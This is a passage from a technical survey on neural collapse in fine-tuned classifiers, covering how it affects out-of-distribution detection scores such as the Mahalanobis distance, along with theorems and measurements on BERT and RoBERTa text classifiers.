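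Collapse causes a similar problem however many examples there are. As the variance within classes approaches zero, dividing by it makes the score extremely sensitive to small deviations. If the standard deviation in the third direction shrinks to 0.001, B's score becomes 250,000, but familiar texts that the model did not train on may also score high because they vary more in that direction. If they vary by 0.01, many of them score around 100 or higher, above A's score of 64. One remedy is to estimate the covariance from held-out familiar texts, because their spread is like that of the familiar texts the detector will score in use.

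Shrinkage also keeps the score finite when a direction has collapsed completely, but that direction's contribution to the score then depends more on the choice of α than on anything measured from the texts. For example, if the third direction has no variance, B scores 375 with α = 0.1 and 3,750 with α = 0.01, while A's score stays between 64 and 67.

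## Theoretical arguments about what collapse does to detection

Neural collapse does not determine where the vectors of unfamiliar texts lie, so each theoretical argument about detection adds an assumption about them. Much of the disagreement between the arguments comes from differences in these assumptions.

### Reasons to expect better detection

Tight clusters leave more empty space. In the three-class example, familiar vectors had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Euclidean detector accepted everything within 0.28 of a class mean. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.028 and the accepted region has a thousandth of its former volume. The detector now rejects an unfamiliar text 0.1 from a class mean, which it used to accept. NC2 also helps by spreading the class means far apart.

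All this assumes that training doesn't move the unfamiliar text's vector. But the same weights process every text, so training that pulls the vectors of familiar texts towards a class mean may pull the unfamiliar one with them.

The two detectors built on neural collapse, NCI and NECO, are supported by arguments that this should not happen. For NCI, Liu and Qin prove that NC1 and NC3 align training vectors with the class weights. They only hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs probably won't align with a weight vector, because the network isn't trained to align them. They tracked this alignment while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The familiar images were better aligned throughout, and after 50 passes through the data NCI had an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.913 for softmax confidence.

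Their explanation of why unfamiliar inputs lie nearer the origin is less convincing. They argue that familiar vectors must be long because the arrangement in NC2 needs space. But NC2 only requires the centred class means to have equal lengths and equal angles between them, so the arrangement can be any size. NC2 also measures lengths from the overall training mean, whereas NCI's length term measures them from the origin.

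NECO's theorem relies even more heavily on assumption. Once familiar vectors have collapsed, their main directions are those spanned by the class means. Ben Ammar and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that the average vector of unfamiliar data is perpendicular to those means (NC5). Everything the theorem implies about unfamiliar data comes from this assumption.

NC5 can also hold when individual unfamiliar inputs look familiar, because it concerns only their average. Suppose a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews, half positive and half negative. The positive ones might land near the "positive" mean and the negative ones near the "negative" mean, on the opposite side of the origin. Their average would have almost no component along the class direction, so NC5 could hold even though nearly every book review looked like a film review. Ben Ammar and colleagues avoid this case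 by also assuming that unfamiliar inputs form their own cluster, perpendicular to all the familiar ones. That is plausible for inputs unrelated to the labels, but much less so for background shift, where the labels still apply.

### Why rescaling alone cannot hurt the Mahalanobis score

One might expect the Mahalanobis score to suffer simply because collapse squeezes some directions almost flat. It does not, as long as the squeezing affects all vectors alike. Suppose fine-tuning replaced every vector v, familiar or not, with v′ = Av + b, where A is an invertible matrix. The class means become Aμ_c + b, and the within-class covariance becomes A Σ_W Aᵀ. If the detector re-estimates both, the new squared distance is

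(v′ − μ′_c)ᵀ (A Σ_W Aᵀ)⁻¹ (v′ − μ′_c)

= (v − μ_c)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_W⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (v − μ_c)

= (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

The matrix A cancels, so the score is unchanged. For example, input B lay 0.5 above the first class mean, in a direction where the familiar standard deviation was 0.1, so it scored 25. If training shrinks that direction a hundredfold for all inputs, B's distance from the mean becomes 0.005 and the standard deviation 0.001, and B still scores 25. The label-free and relative versions are unchanged for the same reason. Euclidean, nearest-neighbour, residual and norm scores can change.

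So if fine-tuning makes the Mahalanobis score worse, it must have done more than stretch or shrink the features. It may have removed a direction completely, in which case A has no inverse and information is lost. Or it may have changed the vectors nonlinearly. The class clouds can then have shapes that one shared covariance describes badly, or familiar and unfamiliar vectors can move in different ways.

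The cancellation also requires the exact inverse of the covariance. With the shrinkage formula that Talur and colleagues used, and α = 0.1, B's score falls from 25 to 0.04 after the hundredfold squeeze. The formula adds a share of the average variance to every direction, and in a nearly flat direction this addition is much larger than the real variance. As a result, the regularised score barely reflects the information that the vector still contains in that direction.

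### Features that do not help predict the label

A classifier trained only on film reviews doesn't need to record that a text is about a film. If it drops this feature, it may give an enthusiastic book review the same vector as an enthusiastic film review. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) formalize this intuition as a theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse*.

The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) is the uncertainty about a, measured here in bits, and the mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing b reduces that uncertainty. The assumptions are:

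- The input x has two independent parts, domain features x_d and class features x_y. They correspond roughly to the background and semantic features in Arora and colleagues' account.
- The class features determine the label y, and all training inputs come from one domain.
- The representation z is a function of x and is "sufficient", which means it keeps all the information that x holds about y.
- Among sufficient representations, training finds one that minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y). This objective, called the information bottleneck, penalises information about the input and rewards information about the label.

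The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation contains nothing about the domain features. The proof can be condensed into four steps:

1. Since z is a function of x, the penalty I(x; z) equals H(z).
2. Every sufficient z has the same I(z; y), namely H(y). The objective therefore ranks sufficient representations by H(z) alone.
3. Because the domain and class features are independent, any information about the domain comes on top of the information about the label: H(z) ≥ H(y) + I(x_d; z).
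4. A representation that records only the label has entropy H(y), the lowest possible. Any other minimiser must match it, which requires I(x_d; z) = 0.

With two equally common labels and four equally common writing styles, recording the label takes 1 bit, and recording both the label and the style takes 3 bits. A representation with the minimum entropy has exactly one vector per class, which is the limiting case of NC1.

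The proof is sound given its assumptions, but they are strong. Standard classifier training has no term that penalises H(z), and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

A larger gap between the theorem and detection is that the theorem measures information only over the training distribution. Suppose a network trained on film reviews, but no book reviews, gives every film review the vector of its label and would give every book review a vector far away. Its training objective has the same value as that of a network that treats the two kinds of review alike. The conclusion that a book review lands on a known class therefore also depends on assuming that the network ignores domain features outside the training data.

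Full collapse predicts too much if every possible input is assumed to get one of the C class vectors. Texts from new classes would then be as undetectable as texts from new sources, and fine-tuning could never help with new-class shift. Partial compression is more consistent with a trade-off between the two kinds of shift. The network keeps the features that distinguish the known classes, and new classes often differ in some of these features, while new sources often do not.

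Yang and colleagues extend their argument to partial compression with Fano's inequality, which puts a floor under the error rate of any classifier that has limited information. If half the inputs are familiar and half unfamiliar, it reduces to

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I

where e is the detector's error rate, I is the number of bits z holds about which group an input belongs to, and H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If z holds 0.1 bits, every detector makes at least 32% errors; with 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. The inequality works in one direction only. Good detection proves that the information is there, but poor detection may just reflect a poor score. Yang and colleagues accordingly note that their experiments do not show the information to be zero.

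Those experiments, all on images, fit partial loss. Yang and colleagues used datasets that each come from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, and held back a third of the classes. They applied the nearest-neighbour score to DINOv2, an image transformer pretrained without labels. The figures are averages over ten datasets:

| DINOv2 features | FPR95, unseen classes | FPR95, other domains |
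|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |

Fine-tuning improved detection of unseen classes and worsened detection of other domains, as expected from partial compression. But an FPR95 of 25.4% is still far below the 95% expected from a detector with no information. On the same fine-tuned features, FPR95 for other domains was 18.5% with the Mahalanobis score and 43.0% with softmax confidence, so the features still held much information that softmax confidence did not use.

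### A geometric version of the argument

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, uses distances instead of bits. It considers the few directions that contain most of the variation between classes. Let τ² be an upper bound on the average squared length of the part of each vector outside these directions, and let ε be the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs within them. The paper shows that the distributions of nearest-neighbour scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ by at most ε + 4τ². If both quantities are small, the score cannot separate the two groups.

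They derive similar limits for softmax confidence and for a Mahalanobis score with a constant added to the covariance. The shrinkage example above shows this effect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) likewise argues that the compression caused by collapse makes image detectors miss unfamiliar inputs with simple structure.

The bound depends on the premise that unfamiliar inputs, too, have little length outside the class directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tests this on image classifiers trained on eight single-domain datasets. Unfamiliar images had more length outside the class directions than familiar ones in 38 of 40 training splits. The directions that a subspace residual measures therefore still carry some signal, even if the vectors are short there.

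The degree of collapse alone does not predict how badly detection fails. Six of the eight classifiers had about as many effective directions of variation as classes, a sign of severe collapse. The classifier of rock photographs had about 62 times as many directions as classes, so by this theory it should have detected other domains comparatively well. But in the group's 2025 experiments with the same type of network, its FPR95 on other domains with the Mahalanobis score was 44%, compared with 12.5% and 3.8% for two of the severely collapsed datasets, colon and kidney tissue. The training set-ups may have differed, and the rock photographs are unusually varied (one shows a marble countertop).

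### Feature distortion in a two-layer linear network

The previous arguments concern where training ends up. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse how fine-tuning gets there. They study accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, not detection, and use a model simple enough to solve:

f(x) = wᵀBx

The matrix B turns an input x into a shorter feature vector, and w is the output layer. Fine-tuning adjusts both by gradient descent on the squared error. The gradient with respect to B is a sum of terms proportional to w xᵀ, one for each training input x. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0 in every term and Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not the features in perpendicular directions. Kumar and colleagues call this feature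 distortion. It causes errors because the output layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

Suppose a model computes one feature from inputs with two entries. Its pretrained feature weights, B = (0.6, 0.8), are perfect, and the correct output weight is 2, so the correct outputs are 1.2 for the input (1, 0) and 1.6 for (0, 1). Training inputs lie only along the first axis. Linear probing, which trains the output layer and keeps B frozen, finds the weight 2 and gets both outputs right. Full fine-tuning from an output weight of 0 trains both layers together and ends with B = (1.18, 0.8) and an output weight of 1.02. The model still outputs 1.2 for (1, 0), but it outputs 0.81 instead of 1.6 for (0, 1).

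The general theorem assumes that the pretrained features are close to ideal, that unfamiliar inputs extend beyond the space spanned by the training inputs, and that the output layer starts at random values or zero. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. This holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove the problem, although training the output layer first may. On familiar inputs, fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features are imperfect.

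The example shows how fine-tuning can affect detection despite the invariance argument. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the features of familiar inputs but left the feature of (0, 1) at 0.8, and no single linear map of the features does both. If familiar inputs have a variance of 1 along the first axis, the label-free Mahalanobis score of (0, 1) falls from 1.8 to 0.46, so the unfamiliar input becomes harder to detect.

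But the effect reverses when the initial output weight is 4. Fine-tuning then shrinks the familiar features, and the same score rises from 1.8 to 7.0. Feature distortion explains why detection can change, but not whether it improves or worsens.

Kumar and colleagues tested their predictions on images. Across ten shifted test sets, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%, although fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%). Fine-tuning was more accurate on only two of the shifted sets, both designed to resemble the familiar data closely.

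Fine-tuning moved the features less selectively than in the linear model. On a set of animal photographs, it moved the vectors of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, or 89% as far. A text from a new source shares most of its vocabulary with the training texts, so its vector will probably move too. Probing experiments, which train small classifiers to read linguistic features from hidden states, could test whether text models lose those features during fine-tuning.

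### Theorems about transformers

Most proofs that training leads to collapse simplify the problem as Zhu and colleagues do, by treating the last-layer vectors as free variables. Critics object that real networks follow a different path in training, and that penalising weights is not the same as penalising vectors. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) answer much of this criticism in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that in a deep enough transformer trained with a penalty on its weights, every global minimum of the loss is approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets tighter as layers are added.

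The theorem assumes equally common classes and requires identical contexts to have identical labels. Ordinary next-token prediction violates the second condition because the same context can have several continuations, so the loss cannot fall below a certain level. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which a few passes of fine-tuning may not reach.

The theorem covers only training samples, which is the more important limit for detection. Two transformers with equally large weights that produce the same vectors for all training texts have the same loss, whatever vectors they produce for other texts.

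Two theoretical results from 2026 cover unfamiliar inputs to transformers, but in models that learn a task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that read a labelled table and classify new rows. Its detector briefly trains the model's final part to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still fitting some labelled familiar rows. These aims conflict when the batch is familiar, which keeps the loss on the labelled rows high, and conflict less when it is unfamiliar.

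Nguyen and colleagues prove that this difference appears when the shift is extreme. The proof relies on the features of unfamiliar rows becoming nearly perpendicular to those of familiar rows, which resembles NC5. The theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it, but on nine of them the conflict was still weaker for unfamiliar batches.

*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) studies accuracy in a simplified setting, where a trained transformer can do no better than guessing when the new features are perpendicular to all the training features. The same can happen when the new features span the same space as the training features, so geometric novelty is an unreliable guide to whether the model will fail.

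### Image experiments that control collapse

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a way to force image classifiers to collapse. The method inserts two layers between the network's main body and its output layer, fixes their weights in the evenly spread arrangement of NC2, and scales the resulting vectors to equal length. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* summarises the findings: stronger collapse improved detection but made features less useful on new distributions. The improvement suggests that collapse itself does not ruin detection.

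This result on images supports the argument from empty space and counts against any general claim that collapse harms detection. It is weaker evidence about text classifiers, because fine-tuning can lose information learned in pretraining, and adding collapsed layers does not isolate the effect of that loss.

Researchers even disagree about what earlier image experiments show. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that collapsed models detect unfamiliar inputs better, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as evidence that representations close to collapse make those inputs harder to separate from familiar ones.

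The effect of collapse on detection may depend partly on the score used. *A Systematic Analysis* compared detectors across convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that the detectors' rankings correlated with measures of collapse (coefficients of 0.37 to 0.70). Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed models, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the familiar data did better in less collapsed ones. These correlations come from comparing image models, so they do not show that increasing collapse in a given text classifier would change which score works best.

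## Direct measurements of collapse in fine-tuned text classifiers

The theoretical arguments apply to classifiers that have collapsed or nearly collapsed. Measurements are needed to tell whether ordinary fine-tuning takes a text classifier that far, and the existing ones seem to conflict. RoBERTa classifiers trained to recognise intents have tight clusters and evenly spread class means. In BERT classifiers trained on larger and noisier datasets, NC1 shows no sign of approaching zero, even after long training. The disagreement comes partly from the data and training settings, and partly from which vectors the researchers measured.

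### Class means in fine-tuned intent classifiers

Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three sets of assistant requests and measured where the vectors of familiar requests lay. For comparison, they did the same with a small convolutional network (CNN) trained on the same labels. The ideal cosine in the table is −1/(C − 1), the value NC2 requires for C classes. The figures after "±" are standard deviations.

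| | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 150 | 12 | probably 5 |
| Ideal cosine between centred class means | −0.007 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| RoBERTa, cosine between class means | 0 ± 0.08 | −0.05 ± 0.13 | −0.16 ± 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, length of class means | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 18.09 ± 0.36 | 18.57 ± 0.64 |
| RoBERTa, cosine of examples with own class mean | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| CNN, cosine between class means | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |
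| CNN, cosine of examples with own class mean | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

RoBERTa's cosines look close to the ideal, especially on CLINC150, but they were probably computed from raw class means, while NC2 concerns class means after the overall mean is subtracted. Podolskiy and colleagues define a class mean as the plain average of its vectors and mention no subtraction.

For raw means, the average cosine mostly reflects how far the overall mean lies from the origin. If C class means all have length one and their average cosine is a, the squared length of the overall mean is (1 + (C − 1)a)/C. By this formula, RoBERTa's overall mean on CLINC150 is about 8% as long as a class mean, and the CNN's is about 60%. If the class means are equally long after the overall mean is subtracted, their average cosine is always −1/(C − 1), however unevenly they are arranged. The average therefore cannot test NC2,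 but the spread of the cosines around it can, because that spread would be zero under perfect NC2.

On CLINC150, RoBERTa's spread of 0.08 puts a typical pair of class means within about 5 degrees of a right angle. Random directions in 768 dimensions would come even closer, because their cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.036. Near-right angles between the 150 class means are therefore weak evidence that training arranged them. The contrast with the CNN is more informative. If the CNN's class means are all equally far from the overall mean, subtracting that mean would raise its spread from 0.11 to about 0.17, twice RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's class means also differ less in length, by about 1% on CLINC150 compared with 6% for the CNN.

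The cosines between examples and their own class mean give a rough estimate of NC1. If we assume that all vectors are equally long, we can divide the average squared distance of examples from their class mean by the average squared distance of class means from the overall mean. For RoBERTa, this ratio is about 0.09 on CLINC150, 0.11 on ROSTD and 0.04 on SNIPS. If the class means are evenly spread, NC1 can be no higher than this ratio, because it includes only the scatter along the directions in which the class means differ. These classifiers had therefore collapsed considerably but not completely. The estimate may be too low for new texts, since Podolskiy and colleagues do not specify whether the examples came from the training set.

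Tight clusters did not guarantee good detection. By the same calculation, the CNN has a ratio of 0.28 on CLINC150 but only 0.03 on SNIPS, so its SNIPS clusters were about as tight as RoBERTa's. Yet the Mahalanobis score worked much worse on SNIPS with the CNN than with RoBERTa. The comparison is inexact because the geometry comes from a single split of SNIPS, while the detection results are averaged over several. Still, it fits the theoretical point that the position of unfamiliar vectors matters as much as the tightness of the familiar clusters.

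### Which directions reveal out-of-scope requests

With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis score detected out-of-scope requests almost perfectly on ROSTD, with an AUROC of 0.998, and nearly as well on CLINC150. To explain this result, Podolskiy and colleagues split the score into one term per principal component, the same kind of sum that Ren and colleagues used for images. The components are ordered from largest variance to smallest. If familiar vectors lie close to 150 class means, the first 150 or so components capture nearly all of their variation. An unfamiliar vector that deviates along any of the remaining components then gets a very large term, because familiar vectors vary so little there.

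Podolskiy and colleagues plotted these terms for every request in the CLINC150 test set. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the out-of-scope requests stood out in the components after the 150th. The difference was less clear with the CNN and almost invisible with RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Most out-of-scope requests thus resembled input B, the point outside the plane of the class means in the three-dimensional example.

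Rescaling alone leaves the Mahalanobis score unchanged, so fine-tuning cannot have produced this contrast just by flattening those directions. It must have moved familiar and unfamiliar requests differently. Detectors built on neural collapse rely on this difference, which would not occur if every text fell onto a known class mean. The result applies mainly to new-class shift, because CLINC150's out-of-scope requests match the known ones in style.

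Other comparisons by Podolskiy and colleagues support this reading. A partial score that drops the leading components detected out-of-scope requests about as well as the full score. So did the label-free version with a single mean, and its performance dropped less when they reduced the training data. Euclidean distance, which does not rescale the flattened directions, did much worse than all three.

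The signal also appeared outside the flattened directions. Using fine-tuned BERT, Ren and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis score, which largely cancels those directions, detected CLINC150's out-of-scope requests almost as well as the ordinary score. Some out-of-scope requests probably lie both in a gap between the known intents and outside the space that the intents span.

Most of the requests the detector missed were close in meaning to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's text message. It also accepted a question about an actress's age, apparently because a known intent covers questions about the assistant's age. On SNIPS, detection dropped sharply when one of two similar intents, searching for film screenings and searching for creative works, was known and the other was held out. Some of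 the worst errors on CLINC150 were labeling mistakes. For example, a request for the day's weather forecast was labeled out-of-scope even though the dataset has a weather intent.

RoBERTa also did better than BERT, which Podolskiy and colleagues suggest may be due to its larger and more varied pretraining data. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a full-size one, left the Mahalanobis score's performance almost unchanged but worsened that of softmax confidence. They warn, however, that the Mahalanobis score depends on a geometry that overfitting could damage.

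### Agreement with the nearest class mean

Podolskiy and colleagues took measurements only at the end of fine-tuning. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, tracked each layer of BERT during training. They used four two-class tasks from the GLUE collection of English language-understanding tests: SST-2, RTE, CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing).

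Their measure is based on NC4. For each layer, they computed the class means of the training texts and found the mean closest to each text's vector. The mismatch is the share of texts whose nearest mean belongs to a different class from the one the finished network predicts. Zero mismatch means that a nearest-mean rule at that layer already reproduces the network's decisions.

In image classifiers, the mismatch fell steeply with depth, from 53% after the first block to 0.4% at the last layer on the CIFAR-10 test set. Ben-Shaul and Dekel report a similar ordering across BERT's layers, but they show the text results only as curves and leave out the final layer, where theory predicts the strongest collapse.

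These experiments help show whether text classifiers train long enough to collapse. Ben-Shaul and Dekel fine-tuned all four classifiers for ten passes through the data, and each reached 98.5% accuracy on the training texts. So a pretrained text model can get close to zero training error quickly.

But under the ordinary training loss, test performance on all four text tasks peaked before training accuracy reached 98.5%, whereas all five image networks peaked after they had nearly eliminated training error. The largest drop was on RTE, where test accuracy fell from a peak of 61.0% to 55.2% at the end of training. At that point the classifier got nearly all training pairs right but almost half of the test pairs wrong, so tight training clusters would be weak evidence of where new texts land. Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, as many people do, may also produce a less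 collapsed model than training to the end.

A low mismatch is weak evidence of collapse, because vectors can vary a lot without crossing the boundary between classes. For example, suppose two class means lie at +1 and −1 on a line, and the vectors of each class are spread evenly up to 0.9 on either side of their mean. Every vector is closest to its own class mean, so the mismatch is zero, but NC1 is 0.135. If the vectors spread only up to 0.1 on either side, the mismatch is still zero, but NC1 is about 0.002. Variation at right angles to the line affects neither number.

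Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that NC4 held in image networks whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whatever the values of NC1 to NC3, so they left it out of their main analysis. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* also omits NC4, on the grounds that it describes a classifier's behaviour rather than its geometry.

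Two-class tasks, such as two-class sentiment classification, have a further limitation because they satisfy NC2 automatically. Subtracting the average of the two class means from each mean always leaves two vectors of equal length pointing in opposite directions, whether or not the classifier has been trained.

### BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI

The main evidence against collapse comes from a study of last-layer retraining. Classifiers often rely on misleading cues, and retraining only the final layer on new data can reduce that reliance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suspected that the method works by undoing the effects of neural collapse, so they measured whether collapse occurs.

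They fine-tuned BERT on two text datasets. CivilComments contains about 269,000 training comments from online discussions, labelled toxic or neutral. MultiNLI contains about 206,000 training pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. NC1 fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. At the end of training, its value on the training texts was within a factor of ten of its value on held-out texts.

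Differences in the data explain part of the contrast with the intent classifiers. CivilComments doesn't meet two of the conditions for collapse listed by Wu and Papyan, whose measurements treat each token in the vocabulary as a class. Its classes are very unequal in size, with only 11% of its training comments toxic, and its labels are probably noisy, since people disagree about what counts as toxic. The requests in CLINC150 are mostly unambiguous. Harder tasks also tend to collapse less. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 0.0001 for classifiers of handwritten digits, but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

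The choice of vectors may matter just as much. Hill and colleagues report BERT features with 168,960 entries for CivilComments (220 × 768) and 98,304 for MultiNLI (128 × 768), so they appear to have joined the hidden states of all 220 or 128 token positions into one long vector. The classifier in a standard BERT model uses only one 768-entry vector, derived from the first token. Their image features have 100,352 entries (2,048 × 7 × 7), which likewise matches the output of their convolutional network before it averages over image positions.

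Joining the vectors from all positions can hide collapse in the one that the classifier uses. Suppose the first token's vector, which the classifier uses, has collapsed. Along one direction, the class means lie at +1 and −1, and the variance within each class is 0.01, so NC1 is 0.005. Now add 219 other positions, each with one entry whose class means are +0.1 and −0.1. Because words differ from text to text, let each of these entries vary independently with a variance of 1. NC1 for the long vector is about 0.11, more than twenty times as high, although the first token's vector hasn't changed. Ben-Shaul and Dekel padded each text to 32 tokens to compute the mismatch, so they may have measured all positions too.

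The NC1 values are also less precise than Hill and colleagues suggest. Computing NC1 exactly for CivilComments would take about 425 GiB of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, using three for each estimate on text. They argue that the relative error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. That argument requires the matrix Σ_W Σ_B⁺ to have many eigenvalues of similar size, but with C classes at most C − 1 of them are nonzero. For two classes and three random vectors, their variance formula gives a relative standard deviation of at least 82%. Averaging over three training runs, as they did, reduces it to about 47%. Small differences in NC1 between training and held-out texts are therefore hard to interpret. But noise of this size could hardly hide a fall of several orders of magnitude, so the joined vectors probably did not collapse.

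Hill and colleagues also fine-tuned a convolutional network and an image transformer on photographs of birds and faces, and NC1 did not approach zero in those models either. Papyan and colleagues discovered neural collapse in convolutional networks of this type, among others. This suggests that the measurement or the training settings affected the result more than the use of text did.

### Weight decay and AdamW

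One of those settings is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Ben-Shaul and Dekel fine-tuned BERT with AdamW, as did Hill and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues argue that classifiers reach full neural collapse when trained with Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but not with AdamW. They base this on about 3,900 training runs, nearly all with image networks trained from scratch.

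Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero. Both optimizers divide each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Adam adds the pull to the gradient before this division, while AdamW applies it separately.

Zhao and colleagues use a necessary condition for collapse, which they call NC0: the weight vectors of all classes must add up to zero. This follows from NC2 and NC3, because centred class means add up to zero and the weight vectors must align with them. They then analyse a simplified optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. With three classes that the network cannot yet tell apart, an ordinary gradient moves the weights of the correct class two units one way and those of the other two classes one unit each the other way, so the changes cancel. If only the signs count, all three changes have the same size and no longer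 cancel.

Zhao and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, the resulting imbalance persists under AdamW's kind of weight decay when there are more than two classes. The squared length of the summed weights tends towards (K − 2)²/λ² for K classes and weight decay λ. With two classes, this limit is zero because the changes to the two classes' weights always cancel. With Adam's kind of weight decay, the decay term can eventually reverse the sign of a gradient, so the imbalance can shrink to zero if the learning rate decreases suitably. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect AdamW to prevent collapse in a classifier with 150 intents, but not in a two-class sentiment classifier.

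The table below gives their measurements after 200 passes through the data. The first three columns compare the optimizers under the same set-up on small pictures of clothing. The last three show each optimizer's run with the lowest NC3. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimizer | NC1, common set-up | NC2, common set-up | NC3, common set-up | NC1, best run | NC2, best run | NC3, best run |
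|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW's best run had tighter clusters and more evenly spread class means than the best runs of the other two optimizers. Only NC3, the alignment of the classifier's weights with the class means, did not hold. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse.

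How much the difference between full and partial collapse matters for detection depends on the score. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use only the hidden states, so a failure of NC3 does not affect them directly. NCI depends on NC3, so if AdamW has the same effect on text classifiers, there is less reason to expect NCI to work on them than its results on images suggest.

AdamW's best run also used a weight decay of 5, far more than is usual in fine-tuning. With its learning rate of 0.005, weight decay at first shrank the weights by 2.5% per step. Hill and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of at most 0.00001. Even over 20 passes through CivilComments, about 168,000 steps, this would shrink the weights by less than 0.02% in total, so they effectively trained without weight decay. When Zhao and colleagues trained an image network with SGD and no weight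 decay, NC1 was still about 0.2 after 2,000 passes, compared with 0.02 after 200 passes in their best run with weight decay. Given these results, one would expect the plateau in NC1 that Hill and colleagues observed, even if they had measured only the vector that the classifier reads.

It is still uncertain whether Zhao and colleagues' findings apply to text classifiers. They did not fine-tune pretrained models, and their preliminary tests with small image transformers showed a less clear pattern. In those tests, NC3 fell and then rose as they increased weight decay, with both Adam and AdamW.

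Researchers have also not agreed on a value at which a network counts as collapsed. In practice the measures level off above zero, and their typical sizes differ between datasets and architectures. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare a network's values with its own values at the start of training and with the lowest values across all their runs. For a fine-tuned text classifier, the natural starting point is the pretrained model. Uppaal and colleagues made this kind of comparison by measuring the angles between classes during fine-tuning, but the cosines from Podolskiy and colleagues describe only the fine-tuned models. A more decisive test would track NC1, NC2 and NC3 for the input vector of the classification layer, from the pretrained model to the end of fine-tuning, on both training and held-out texts and at several strengths of weight decay.

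### Loss of pretrained information

Even a complete set of these measurements would not show how much general information fine-tuning removes. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "representational collapse" for this loss.

A model may lose information about grammar without neural collapse, for example early in fine-tuning, while the classes still overlap. A classifier with a low NC1 may still encode topic, style and grammar in directions other than those that separate the classes.

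Aghajanyan and colleagues used probes to test whether the vectors keep general information after fine-tuning. They did not just measure how far the vectors move, because adding the same constant to every vector moves them all without removing any information. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear layer on its vectors for each of six other GLUE tasks. The linear layer should do well if the vectors still contain general information in an accessible form.

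Standard fine-tuning led to worse probe results on all six tasks than the other fine-tuning methods, which limit how much the model's output changes when its input changes slightly. Aghajanyan and colleagues' own variants gave the best result on each task.

In a second experiment, they trained a model on SST-2 and then on three other tasks in turn, training a new probe for SST-2 after each step. The probe's accuracy declined over the sequence with standard fine-tuning but varied much less with their own method. When they repeated a cycle of four tasks three times, the method with the tightest limit on changes also retained more than standard fine-tuning did.

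These results show that standard fine-tuning preserves less general information than the alternatives, but not how much it removes, because they compare fine-tuned models with each other and not with the original pretrained model. The probes also test for abilities such as recognising paraphrases. A detector of background shift needs information about a text's source or style, which a model could keep while losing those abilities, or the reverse.

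A probe can perform poorly even when the information is still present. If fine-tuning has shrunk the variance along a direction to almost zero, a linear probe needs very large weights to use that direction and may not learn them in a limited number of training steps. The Mahalanobis score can still detect a deviation that such a probe misses.

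## Detection with the same model before and after fine-tuning

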